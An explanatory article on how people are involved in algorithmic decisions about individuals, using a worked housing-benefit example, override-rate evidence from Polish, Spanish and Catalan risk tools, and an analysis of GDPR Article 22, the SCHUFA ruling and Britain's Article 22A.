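# Documenting and communicating human involvement in algorithmic decisions

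## What counts as human involvement in an algorithmic decision?

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that depends at least partly on the output of a computer program, such as a score, a category or a recommendation. Public bodies use such programs to check benefit claims, banks to assess loan applications, employers to sort candidates and online platforms to suspend accounts. Human involvement is anything people do that shapes an algorithmic decision, whether years beforehand or months afterwards. People choose what the program should predict, supply its data, act on its output and hear complaints about the result.

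Organisations sometimes give little detail about what the human does. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the benefits ministry, uses an algorithm to pick some claims for review. It released two heavily redacted internal assessments of the data-protection risks. A contributor to *‘There will always be a human intervention’*, a thread on the welfare advisers' forum rightsnet, noted that DWP had blacked out all of part 22 in one assessment, and that part 22 of the other contained only the words in the thread's title. Those words leave open who the person is, what they see and whether they can change anything.

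### A housing-benefit claim from design to appeal

In an invented example, Maureen Daly is 72 and receives £104 a week in housing benefit, a means-tested payment towards rent that British councils administer. Her council runs a program that gives every claim a risk score from 0 to 100, an estimate of how likely the council is to be paying the wrong amount. Caseworkers review every claim that scores above 70, and Mrs Daly's scores 83. A caseworker checks it, concludes that she has more pension income than she declared, and cuts the award to £38. Mrs Daly appeals, and a second officer restores the £104.

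Real councils use a similar system. Each month DWP sends them a file with a risk score for every live housing-benefit claim. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026), a circular to councils, sets out the funding for staff to carry out full reviews of pension-age claims. Councils do not have to review claims in score order. DWP tells them to use local knowledge to find the cases that will yield the most or the largest changes.

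Other people have already made many decisions by the time a score reaches a caseworker. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) treats automated decision-making as a process with human and technical parts, from commissioning a system to investigating its results. At Mrs Daly's council, a manager first had to choose the goal, including whether underpayments mattered as much as overpayments. The real scheme involves the same choice. DWP says its aim is to pay the right amount to the right person, but it describes the indicator it uses to score councils as a measure of their work to find reductions in benefit.

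Analysts then trained the program on old claims, each labelled "right amount" or "wrong amount". The labels came from the findings of earlier caseworkers, so any bad habits of theirs affected the score. DWP has built a similar model for another benefit, Universal Credit, which is paid to people on low incomes. It estimates the risk of fraud when a new claimant asks for an advance on the first payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public description from December 2025, the developers trained the model to predict the outcomes of past requests.

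Somebody also set the threshold at 70. Designers can tune a classifier to produce fewer false alarms or fewer misses, but reducing one increases the other. *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Diakopoulos, 2016) therefore calls the balance an essential value judgement. It gives the example of a man in Boston who could not work after a system wrongly classed his driving licence as fraudulent. In housing benefit, a false alarm means the claimant has to go through a review. Test Valley Borough Council, in Hampshire, tells claimants on its web page *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* that selection does not imply suspicion, but warns that it will suspend the claim of anyone who does not complete the review within a month. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), put the cost of needless housing-benefit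 checks at about £4.4 million.

Mrs Daly's trouble began when a clerk entered a one-off £600 payment of arrears from her former employer's pension scheme as monthly income. She had declared £160 a month, and the mismatch raised her score.

The review should have caught this. DWP defines a full case review as considering all the current details of the claim, the evidence for them and any other recent information the council can find. It funds this work at an average of £27.45 a case. Mrs Daly's caseworker saw £600 on a bank statement, took it as confirmation and never opened the pension scheme's letter, which was in the file. This was automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) relays the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's argument that decision makers in many occupations are encouraged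 to defer to software, even where there is evidence that it is making harmful mistakes.

DWP tries to prevent such deference in its checks on advances. The employee who handles a flagged request does not see a risk rating or learn that a model produced the referral. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group, so that a referral alone is weaker evidence of fraud.

A reviewer overrides an algorithm by reaching a different result from the one it proposed, and the override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change. The term is harder to apply to Mrs Daly's case because the program only marked her claim as probably wrong and never proposed £38. A caseworker who left the award at £104 would have overridden the flag, but her score might still have stood at 83. Some older tools restricted what staff could do with the score itself. Big Brother Watch describes risk-based verification,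 software that one in three councils once used on claims for housing benefit and council tax support. Officers could sometimes raise a score that looked wrong to them, but they could not lower it.

On appeal, the second officer opened the letter and corrected Mrs Daly's award, but this did not correct any other claims with a one-off payment in the monthly income field. People who monitor results across the whole caseload, and who may never see her case, are responsible for finding those errors. Their work is part of human oversight, the organised monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene in single cases or across many.

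Monitoring also relies on earlier human judgements. In DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025), a flagged request counts as a correct referral if a human decision maker then refused payment. A model measured this way would look accurate if reviewers simply refused every request it flagged. DWP reports that its model is about three times better than random selection at identifying risky requests. That figure deserves more weight because the reviewers did not know which referrals came from the model.

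### How much the algorithm decides, and when people step in

A solely automated decision is one that an organisation takes about a person without meaningful human involvement. Mrs Daly would have received one if the council's software had recalculated her award and sent the letter without anyone looking at the case. Her decision was instead made with decision support, in which a person makes the decision and uses the algorithm's output as advice. If an officer had pulled her file for a routine yearly check and worked out the award by hand, no algorithm would have been involved. Human involvement meets the legal standard of "meaningful" when the person can and does weigh the case and can change the outcome. A caseworker who approves whatever appears on the screen may not meet that standard.

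One system can produce both automated and human decisions. In its record of the advances model, DWP states that there is no automated decision-making and that a human makes every payment decision, but it also compares the delay for flagged requests with the delay for requests "approved automatically". Most likely, a person examines the requests that the model or another fraud check flags, and the rest are approved without review. Few applicants will object to automatic approval, but in housing benefit, a claimant whom the council underpays may wait a long time for anyone to notice if their claim scores low.

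Timing matters as much as the degree of automation. A good check by a reviewer before the decision takes effect spares the affected person (the person the decision is about) any loss. Review on request comes later, and only if that person knows something went wrong and has the energy to pursue it. Mrs Daly, for example, lived on £66 a week less until her appeal succeeded.

Monitoring across many cases can reveal patterns that an employee reviewing one request at a time cannot see. DWP found that its advances model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, although reviewers then refused the two groups at equivalent rates. The model was also more likely to refer people in some age groups, and those referrals were less likely to be correct. DWP kept the model in use and decided to retrain it.

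### Two levels of record and their readers

Organisations can document human involvement at two levels. A system description covers the standing arrangements: who chose the goal, who set the threshold, what reviewers see and what they may change. A transparency record is such a description of a tool and its use, published by the organisation. A decision record is internal and covers one case, including who did what and when. Cobbe and colleagues want records that let people review both individual decisions and the whole process, and they stress recording what actually occurs. Mrs Daly's case shows why decision records are necessary. Her council could truthfully state in its system description that caseworkers have access to all the evidence, but only the record of her own case could show that her caseworker left the letter unopened.

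The housing-benefit circular shows how far a case record can fall short of that. DWP monitors the dates of the review, its outcome, the weekly award before and after, and the cause of any overpayment, but has no field for who carried out the review or their reasoning. It also instructs staff to log these reviews as referrals for a high risk score, even when they found the case from another source. An analyst who used those entries to work out how often reviews came from the score and how often from a colleague's local knowledge would get the wrong answer. The entries are adequate for their purpose of counting funded reviews, but they are a poor account of human involvement.

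Different readers need different information from these records. The affected person needs a notice from the organisation about the decision or the use of the system, in terms they can act on. A reviewer hearing an appeal needs the evidence that the first reviewer had and the reasons for the result. An auditor, who tests whether practice matches the rules, needs many decision records that can be compared. Reviewers at the first check may judge better with less information. DWP withholds the risk rating from its staff so that they judge the request on its merits, and it tells the public that it does so.

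Regulators can often see information that the public cannot. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, asked whether DWP's advances model used nationality as a risk factor. IMA (2026) reports that DWP shared classified information, partly during a visit to its premises, and that the authority was assured nationality was not a factor. The authority could publish only a high-level reference to those assurances. This gives claimants some reassurance, but they have to take the authority's word for it. The assurances are also compatible with the disparity DWP measured, since a model can refer one group more often without using group membership as an input.

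Members of the public who request information themselves have had mixed results. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) examined 51 freedom-of-information requests about the fraud-detection tools used by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). DWP answered seven in full and 24 in part. Currie and Spring established from the replies that flagged claims go to at least one human caseworker, but they still called for DWP to disclose more about its safeguards for claimants.

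### Where the demand for disclosure came from

An early call to disclose human involvement in algorithms came from journalism. In spring 2015, Nicholas Diakopoulos, a computational journalism researcher, led a workshop at Columbia University where about 50 people from the news media and academia discussed what organisations might reveal about their algorithms. The next year he published a list of five categories of information to disclose: human involvement, data, the model, inferencing (the system's classifications or predictions and their errors) and algorithmic presence (whether an algorithm is in use at all).

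Diakopoulos included in human involvement the algorithm's goal and intent, the people who directly control it, those who oversee it and answer for it, and the team that built it. He wanted the people involved to be named, arguing that they might then feel more responsible, and that disclosure would reward good work and make it harder to coast on the efforts of others. He conceded that in collective work it is hard to establish who did what or who caused a particular error. This is true of Mrs Daly's case, where a clerk, a caseworker and whoever designed the income field all contributed. His categories also fit the system better than a single decision, because they would identify the owner of the risk score but not the officer who misread the bank statement.

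He also noticed a problem with American freedom-of-information law, which does not require agencies to create documents that do not already exist. If a program computes something and nobody stores it, a request cannot obtain it, so he proposed audit trails. For the same reason, a request cannot obtain a caseworker's reasons if nobody recorded them.

*Algorithmic Transparency in the News Media* (Diakopoulos and Koliska, 2017), the academic account of the workshop, rearranged the list of possible disclosures into layers such as the data, the model, the inference and the interface. Human involvement was no longer a separate category, but it still mattered. Writing in the Columbia Journalism Review (2016), Diakopoulos called the entanglement of people in algorithmic systems essential context for any disclosure. Treating human involvement as part of every layer is more accurate, since people do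 act at each one, but if a form has no heading for it, nobody is responsible for recording it. The Columbia Journalism Review article also offers a way to avoid overwhelming readers with detail. BuzzFeed News had linked its investigation into tennis match-fixing to a separate, accessible article about the work, which led to a detailed method and then to the annotated code, so readers could stop at the level they needed.

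Both works concern disclosure to readers and the public at large, whereas *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (Veale, Binns and Van Kleek, 2018) concerns the person a decision affects. HCI is human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design systems they can understand and control. The three researchers presented their short paper at a workshop in April 2018, shortly before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, took effect. The GDPR places special conditions on significant decisions that are solely automated, so they asked how an organisation or a regulator could tell whether human input was meaningful. They also asked how that input might be "justified and documented" in a usable form that the organisation could give to the affected person. They thought the answer would need purpose-built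 interfaces and more user studies.

Veale and colleagues also argued that if an organisation expects a system to outperform people, routine disagreement with it is at best arbitrary and at worst harmful, which leaves reviewers little room for meaningful input. They concluded that such systems must always count as solely automated, and saw this as a reason to build systems that people can add something to. The conclusion seems too strong, because a program may outperform caseworkers on average and still lack information that one of them has, such as a letter about a one-off payment. Disagreement on that basis is neither arbitrary nor harmful, though their argument does apply to a reviewer who has only the program's own data.

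The other task they set for the field concerns the GDPR's requirement that organisations explain the "envisaged consequences" of automated processing, meaning its expected effects on the person. Veale and colleagues found the phrase far from clear. The regulators' guidance at the time gave a single example, an app that shows insurance applicants how dangerous driving would affect their premiums. Research on explanations offered limited help because most of the tools served users of decision-support systems, not the people subject to the decisions. The paper sets out an agenda and reports no experiments, so it leaves open which forms of explanation work, but it does distinguish information about the effects of processing from information about how a system produces its output. Before she sent in her bank statement, Mrs Daly needed to know that a review could take £66 a week from her and that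 failing to reply might stop her payments altogether, neither of which she would have learned from an account of how the program arrived at 83.

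## How often do human reviewers change what the algorithm proposes?

Mrs Daly's council could truthfully tell her that a caseworker had reviewed her claim, whether the caseworker had read every page of the file or clicked "accept" without reading any. The override rate, meaning how often reviewers change the algorithm's result, may help tell these cases apart, since a reviewer who never changes anything is probably adding little. In three European systems, reviewers changed roughly 1% to 5% of results. Even an exact rate would not show whether they changed the right ones.

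### Override rates in Poland and Spain

Clerks in Poland overrode just under 1 in 100 results from software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, according to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions. The software, introduced in 2014, calculated a score from 24 pieces of information, some of them from an interview in which the clerk had to match each answer to a fixed list. Clerks could then accept or refuse the result. A person's group determined the help they could apply for, and job centres had little to offer the third group, which included about 30% of people. AlgorithmWatch takes the override rate from "early statistics" and doesn't give a period or number of cases, so the rate may have changed before the government's deadline of December 2019 for scrapping the system.

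Trust in the software cannot explain all of that agreement, because 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each decision, and they feared trouble from supervisors if anyone later questioned a change. The national rate of 1% is also an average across towns where practice varied. In many areas the computer's result was effectively final, while elsewhere clerks treated it as one part of a wider assessment or adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person expected.

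Spanish police use VioGén, a system that estimates the risk that a man who has abused his partner will do so again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software assigns one of five risk levels, and the level determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers reportedly keep the assigned level in about 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) attributes the figure to a 2014 study. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, presents it as its own finding in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, and officials were still citing it a decade after the first study, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The rate may have held steady for ten years, or people may have kept repeating an old figure. Eticas had to reverse-engineer the system from outside because the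 free internal audit it offered the interior ministry never took place, and The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) cautions that Eticas had limited data.

The remaining 5% also covers only cases where the officer thought the level was too low. Martínez Cristóbal's legal study of Spanish risk scores, *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (2026), explains that officers may raise a VioGén level but never lower it, and that they must justify the change in an additional report. An officer who thinks a level is too high cannot record that disagreement as an override.

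Violence often followed negligible or low ratings, which officers had the power to raise. The Star gives interior ministry figures showing that about 8% of women whom the software rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those it rated at low risk, reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, 55 of the women had a negligible or low rating, though nobody can judge that figure without knowing what share of all assessed women had such ratings. These numbers do not prove that the officers were careless, because an officer may have had no more information than the questionnaire held.

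The third system, RisCanvi, estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, harm themselves, attack others in prison or break the terms of their sentence. It has been in use since 2009, and its risk levels inform decisions on parole and prison conditions (Singh and Castillo, 2026, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*). About a hundred of its 750 daily users were "validators", who checked the software's level against the information that colleagues had entered. Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, estimated in an interview for AlgorithmWatch that the two matched "in 95% of cases, if not more", but he gave no period or count (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). Gemma Galdon Clavell, the head of Eticas, later told Euronews (2024) that nobody measures how staff handle the software's suggestions,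 which would make the 95% figure an experienced official's impression.

### Reviewers look hardest at the cases the software favours

An average can also hide who gets a review at all. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, examined employers that use software to score job applicants. Most described their tools as decision support, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went forward. *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO's report on the findings, concludes that in practice these employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

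In the ICO's case study, a manager has a large number of applications to review. The software rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open every candidate's answers. The manager was told in training to review all the scores, but starts with the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards these rejections as rubber-stamped, even though a person clicked the button. A successful applicant in the same competition may have had a careful human assessment.

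Suppose that 100 people apply, and the software rates 20 green, 30 amber and 50 red. The manager reads all the greens and turns down six, promotes two ambers and leaves every red unchanged. The override rate is 8%, higher than in any of the three public systems above, but it is zero for the half of the applicants marked for rejection. A rejected applicant would learn more from the rate among the reds than from the overall rate. Some employers have no manager review rejections at all. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff, by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

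The ICO also describes a process that it accepts as real human involvement. A recruiter goes through every candidate's score and answers, consults material that the software lacked, such as CVs, and then decides.

### Why agreement is the easier course

The Polish clerks and the hiring managers were short of time, but reviewers with enough time may also defer to the algorithm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews the research on automation bias, which psychologists divide into two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they fail to act because the software raised no alert, such as overlooking an underpaid claimant because the score is only 12. They make a commission error when they follow the software's advice against the evidence, as Mrs Daly's caseworker did.

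Martínez Cristóbal puts more weight on the reviewer's career than on psychology. An official who contradicts the software has to write a justification, and takes the blame alone if a released prisoner commits a crime. If the official followed the software, the institution treats the crime as a fault in the procedure or an ordinary statistical error. Martínez Cristóbal draws this argument largely from legal and sociological writing and does not measure how much these incentives matter. The argument fits what the Polish clerks reported about their supervisors. It also suggests that training on automation bias would achieve little while disagreeing with the software remained the riskier choice.

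Reviewers can also have incentives to override the algorithm. Green cites several studies in which American judges frequently overrode a computer's recommendation to release defendants before trial and detained them instead. A judge may worry more about a released defendant committing a crime than about a defendant spending an unnecessary month in jail. A high override rate may therefore also be a sign of a problem.

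### How good and bad review produce the same rate

Imagine that Mrs Daly's council lets its software propose a new weekly award for each of 1,000 claims, and that a caseworker accepts or changes each proposal. Let *e* be the error rate, the share of proposals that are wrong. Let *d* be the share of those errors that the caseworker catches, and *f* the share of correct proposals that the caseworker wrongly changes. Both kinds of change count as overrides, so:

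override rate = *e*·*d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

If *e* is 5%, the software gets 50 of 1,000 awards wrong. A careful caseworker who catches 80% of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct awards overrides 40 wrong awards and 9.5 correct ones, or 49.5 in total. A caseworker who ignores the files and changes 5% of the proposals at random overrides 2.5 wrong awards and 47.5 correct ones, or 50 in total. The table assumes that both caseworkers arrive at the right figure whenever they change a wrong award, which overstates the random caseworker's accuracy.

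| Per 1,000 claims | Careful caseworker (*d* = 80%, *f* = 1%) | Random caseworker (*d* = 5%, *f* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 49.5 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 2.5 |
| Correct awards spoiled | 9.5 | 47.5 |
| Wrong awards after review | 19.5 | 95 |

Both caseworkers would agree with the software about 95% of the time, as the Spanish police reportedly do, but one would cut the number of wrong awards from 50 to about 20 and the other would nearly double it.

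Review lowers the number of errors only when *e*·*d* is larger than (1 − *e*)·*f*. At an error rate of 5%, a caseworker who catches 80% of the errors lowers the total only by wrongly changing less than about 4.2% of the correct awards. If better software brings the error rate down to 1%, the limit falls to about 0.8%. The careful caseworker in the table would then catch 8 errors and create 9.9 new ones. Whether people who disagree with a superior system do harm, as Veale, Binns and Van Kleek worry, depends on how low they keep *f*.

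The Correctional Service of Canada reached a similar view in its 2015 literature review, *Exploring inconsistencies between actuarial measures and final decisions*. The review accepts that staff must sometimes depart from a risk score, but advises them to do so judiciously and within the structure that policy provides. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Their most demanding standard requires people to intervene on wrong outputs and trust sound ones, so that the risks from human intervention fall along with the risks from the software. Severity needs separate attention because the formula counts every mistake equally. A caseworker who restores £66 a week to one pensioner and causes two £1 errors has increased the number of wrong awards, but most people would still want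 to keep that caseworker.

A very low override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have caught, because each correction requires an override. The share of errors caught, *d*, therefore cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate, *e*. If 5% of the Polish profiles were wrong, clerks who changed 1% of them caught at most a fifth of the errors, even if every change was right.

Agreement between reviewers and the algorithm is least informative when the predicted event is rare. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit published by the Catalan justice department, used 220,672 RisCanvi evaluations from 2010 to 2021. The auditors found that the short screening version was right in 96% of its ratings of the risk that a prisoner would break the terms of the sentence, but that it had given a high rating to none of the prisoners who did so within six months. Only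 about 0.5% of evaluations preceded such a breach, so a "low" rating was nearly always correct. A validator who approved every screening result would also have been right 96% of the time, but would have missed every prisoner who broke the terms in that period.

### Evidence on how well reviewers do

Field evidence on *d* and *f* is mostly discouraging. Green reports that London police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were, so the officers must have accepted many false matches. The American judges, by contrast, often departed from the recommendations, and studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. It is harder to call each detention a mistake, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but a racial gap between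 people with equal scores is difficult to defend as better judgement.

Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better, overriding many of their software's errors, according to an evaluation that Green cites. The software predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, and staff use the score when deciding which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Green also cites contrary evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' judgements worse, and does not explain why Allegheny's staff succeeded.

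*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) used a controlled experiment to compare people's predictions before and after they saw advice from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Participants used factors such as criminal history to predict whether released prisoners would commit a new crime and return to prison within two years. Some then saw the software's prediction for the same person and could revise their own. The participants were online workers, students and practitioners of data science and criminology, and professionals who used RisCanvi in their jobs. The researchers measured accuracy by how reliably participants rated people who returned to prison as higher risk than people who did not.

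Participants moved their predictions towards the software's, and every group became slightly more accurate. The professionals performed best overall. However, the only statistically significant gains the researchers report are those of the specialists and students over the online workers, so it is uncertain whether the advice itself helped. The answers did not affect any prisoner's freedom. One of the researchers, Antonio Andrés Pueyo, was a main creator of RisCanvi. In focus groups, the professionals rejected a fully automated system but valued the software for training and for checking their own view of difficult cases.

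This result is compatible with Green's pessimism. Portela and colleagues compared the same people's decisions before and after they received advice, which tests whether software helps a human decision maker. Green accepts that it can. Oversight policies, however, assume that software with a reviewer does better than software alone, and Green finds that people usually disagree with the software at the wrong moments. An agency that reports better decisions since it gave its staff a risk score has therefore not yet shown that the staff correct the score.

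### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Governments have nevertheless made human review a central safeguard. Green collected 41 documents that set rules or guidance for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned disputed American risk tools in criminal justice and child protection. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made by "solely" automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

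Green thinks that all three approaches fail. Most high-stakes public systems already have a person at the end, so a rule about solely automated decisions does not apply to them, and an agency can escape it by adding a nominal reviewer. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and the research gives little reason to expect that they will. The documents that require meaningful input do not define it precisely, but they agree that reviewers should have the authority to disagree, understand how the software works and weigh all the relevant information. American judges have always had the authority to disagree, but Green points out that it did not make their overrides sound.

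Green also argues that these policies legitimise flawed tools. If an agency can answer every complaint about its software by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, it has less reason to fix or abandon the software, and the official takes the blame for the software's mistakes. Green's documents contain many such answers. Allegheny County's human services department argued that its tool would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their discretion. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing, reasoning that judges decide how much weight to give them. Outside Green's collection, AlgorithmWatch reports that a prisoner in Catalonia would find it very difficult to appeal against a RisCanvi result, because judges regard the prison administration as the real decision maker.

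This evidence shows that institutions use human discretion as a defence, but not that they would have given up the tools without it. The defence can also fail, as it did in Poland. Clerks there formally made the final decision, but the state audit office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, the human rights commissioner took it to the constitutional court, and the government decided to abolish it. The court objected that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use, and the clerks' role did not address that objection.

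Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and then win approval in a public review before using it. Green does not recommend removing the reviewers. The requirement would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which can now often satisfy the rules by naming a reviewer but would then need better evidence than an override rate.

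### Estimating how many errors reviewers catch

Mrs Daly's council could estimate *d* and *f* with test cases. Its staff would prepare files for which they already knew the right award, attach a correct proposal to some and a wrong one to others, and add them unmarked to the caseworkers' ordinary queue. The share of wrong proposals that caseworkers change estimates *d*, and the share of correct proposals they change estimates *f*. If they change 40 of 50 wrong proposals, the estimate for *d* is 80%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. Measuring *f* takes many more files because it is usually small. If the true rate were 1%, 200 correct proposals would produce about two changes, too few to distinguish 1% from 2%.

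The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones. A good test file would contain a one-off payment entered as monthly income, with a letter several pages later explaining the payment. Caseworkers who came across ten such errors in a morning would soon become suspicious, so the council should include only a few at a time, and it must ensure that no test decision reaches a real claimant. The control group in DWP's checks on advances is similar, except that nobody knows the right answer to those requests beforehand.

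Test cases can also train caseworkers. Portela and colleagues describe an influential 2018 experiment in which online workers predicted reoffending better than COMPAS, an American risk score. The workers learned after each prediction whether the person had reoffended. In later research without that feedback, people did worse than the algorithm. Caseworkers may never find out that they approved a wrong award, but the council can tell them within days which planted errors they missed.

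The alternative is to audit real decisions later. An experienced officer takes a random sample of closed claims and works out each award from the full file, without seeing the software's proposal or the caseworker's decision. The sample must include claims that the caseworker left unchanged, because these contain the errors the caseworker missed. For the careful caseworker in the table, about 10 of the 950 unchanged awards are wrong, so an officer who checks 400 of them should find about four errors. For the random caseworker, the officer should find about 20. A sample of the overrides would distinguish the two caseworkers just as clearly, because about 81% of the careful caseworker's changes correct an error, compared with 5% of the random one's. The officer can then estimate *e*, *d* and *f* by scaling both samples up to the whole caseload. Successful appeals can't replace a random sample,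 because they leave out every mistake that nobody contested.

Both methods need a right answer to compare with. In housing benefit, a letter from a pension scheme can provide it. For reoffending, the answer is not known until years later and takes work to establish. Singh and Castillo had to decide which of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons had led to a new offence and a new prison term within five years. A return to prison did not prove reoffending, because slow courts sometimes send people back for crimes committed before their first sentence. The researchers worked with specialists in sentence enforcement to turn the legal rules into a program, and corrected it until its labels matched the specialists' labels.

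Even a perfect label covers only people who were free to reoffend, so it can't show how a prisoner who was refused parole would have behaved. Employers likewise have no record of how well rejected candidates would have done the job. To find out whether managers are letting bad red ratings stand, an employer will need someone to read a random sample of the rejected applications in full.

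## How much human involvement takes a decision out of the rules on automated decisions?

Whether caseworkers at Mrs Daly's council read the files matters legally, because data-protection law sets special rules for automated decisions. Those rules apply to the cut in her award unless a person took a real part in the decision. If they apply, she can demand that a person look at her case. The council can't rely on simply saying that a caseworker decided, because the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with it. In the Uber litigation of 2021 to 2023, two Dutch courts looked at the same review process and reached opposite conclusions, largely because the second wanted proof that the reviewers had done something.

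### Article 22 and the regulators' test

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Green notes that many countries outside the EU have passed or proposed similar restrictions.

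Human review therefore takes a decision out of Article 22 if it is real and happens before the decision is made. Review after a complaint is a safeguard, but the original decision remains automated.

European regulators warn in guidelines last revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement" (quoted by the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in *Meaningful Human Intervention*, 2025). The involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data. The reviewer also needs the authority and competence to change the decision, according to Metikoš's (2023) summary of the test in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a legal commentary on the Uber rulings. If staff routinely apply a computer's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

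The guidelines also tell organisations to record in their data-protection risk assessments how much human involvement there is in a decision, and at what stage. DWP's two redacted assessments are of this type.

### SCHUFA and the score that decides

Adding a human reviewer may not take a decision out of the rules if an earlier score has already determined the result. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for a woman who had applied for a loan, and the bank turned her down. When she asked how SCHUFA had worked out the score, it withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

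In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would have said it decided nothing and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

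The ruling makes the reviewers' actual behaviour relevant, so an override rate has some legal value despite its weaknesses. Polish clerks who changed fewer than 1 in 100 results would struggle to show that they did not draw strongly on the software, although the court set no threshold percentage.

Mrs Daly's case differs from SCHUFA because her score of 83 sent her claim to a caseworker but did not produce the £38 figure, which came from a misread bank statement. The cases would be more alike if the council suspended payments to everyone who scored above 70. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU.

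Complying with the AI Act, the EU's separate law on artificial intelligence, does not guarantee that a decision escapes Article 22 either. The Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay alert to automation bias, and the organisations that use them to appoint competent overseers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues, in light of SCHUFA, that an organisation could meet these duties and still make an automated decision. This seems right, since a well-trained overseer may monitor a whole system without considering any one person's case.

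### Britain's Article 22A and the ICO's draft guidance

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament put the regulators' word "meaningful" into the statute but largely left others to define it. When organisations assess whether human involvement is meaningful, the statute does require them to consider how far they reached the decision through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

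The ICO, the data-protection regulator, set out five criteria in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, dated 31 March 2026. The ICO uses "ADM" to mean solely automated decisions with significant effects, and it gives approving or refusing housing support as one example of a legal effect. The table applies the criteria to the caseworker who cut Mrs Daly's award.

| What the ICO expects of the reviewer | Mrs Daly's caseworker |
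|---|---|
| Reviews the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Yes: the check came before the cut |
| Can influence the outcome | Yes: the caseworker set the new award |
| Has the discretion and authority to alter the decision | Yes: the caseworker could have left it at £104 |
| Has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Uncertain: the council would need to produce its training records |
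| Takes into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision | Only in part: the caseworker read the bank statement but not the pension scheme's letter |

Mrs Daly could argue that a caseworker who ignored the decisive document did not take the relevant data into account. The council could reply that the caseworker examined evidence and made a mistake. The council probably has the better argument, because a person who decides badly has still made the decision. It would lose that argument if the caseworker had opened nothing. Only a record of what the caseworker read could show which happened.

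The ICO wants reviewers to apply the criteria in every decision they make about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Human review on appeal is not enough either. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats those decisions as solely automated.

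People who only design a system or type in its data do not count as meaningfully involved in its decisions either. The manager, analysts and clerk who shaped Mrs Daly's score were therefore not meaningfully involved, in the legal sense, in the decision about her. The ICO does treat a decision as human when a machine only applies a simple rule that people set in advance, such as rejecting payment cards that a shop has decided not to accept. Because Mrs Daly's score is an evaluation of her, a fixed threshold of 70 may not qualify as such a rule, even if it resembles one.

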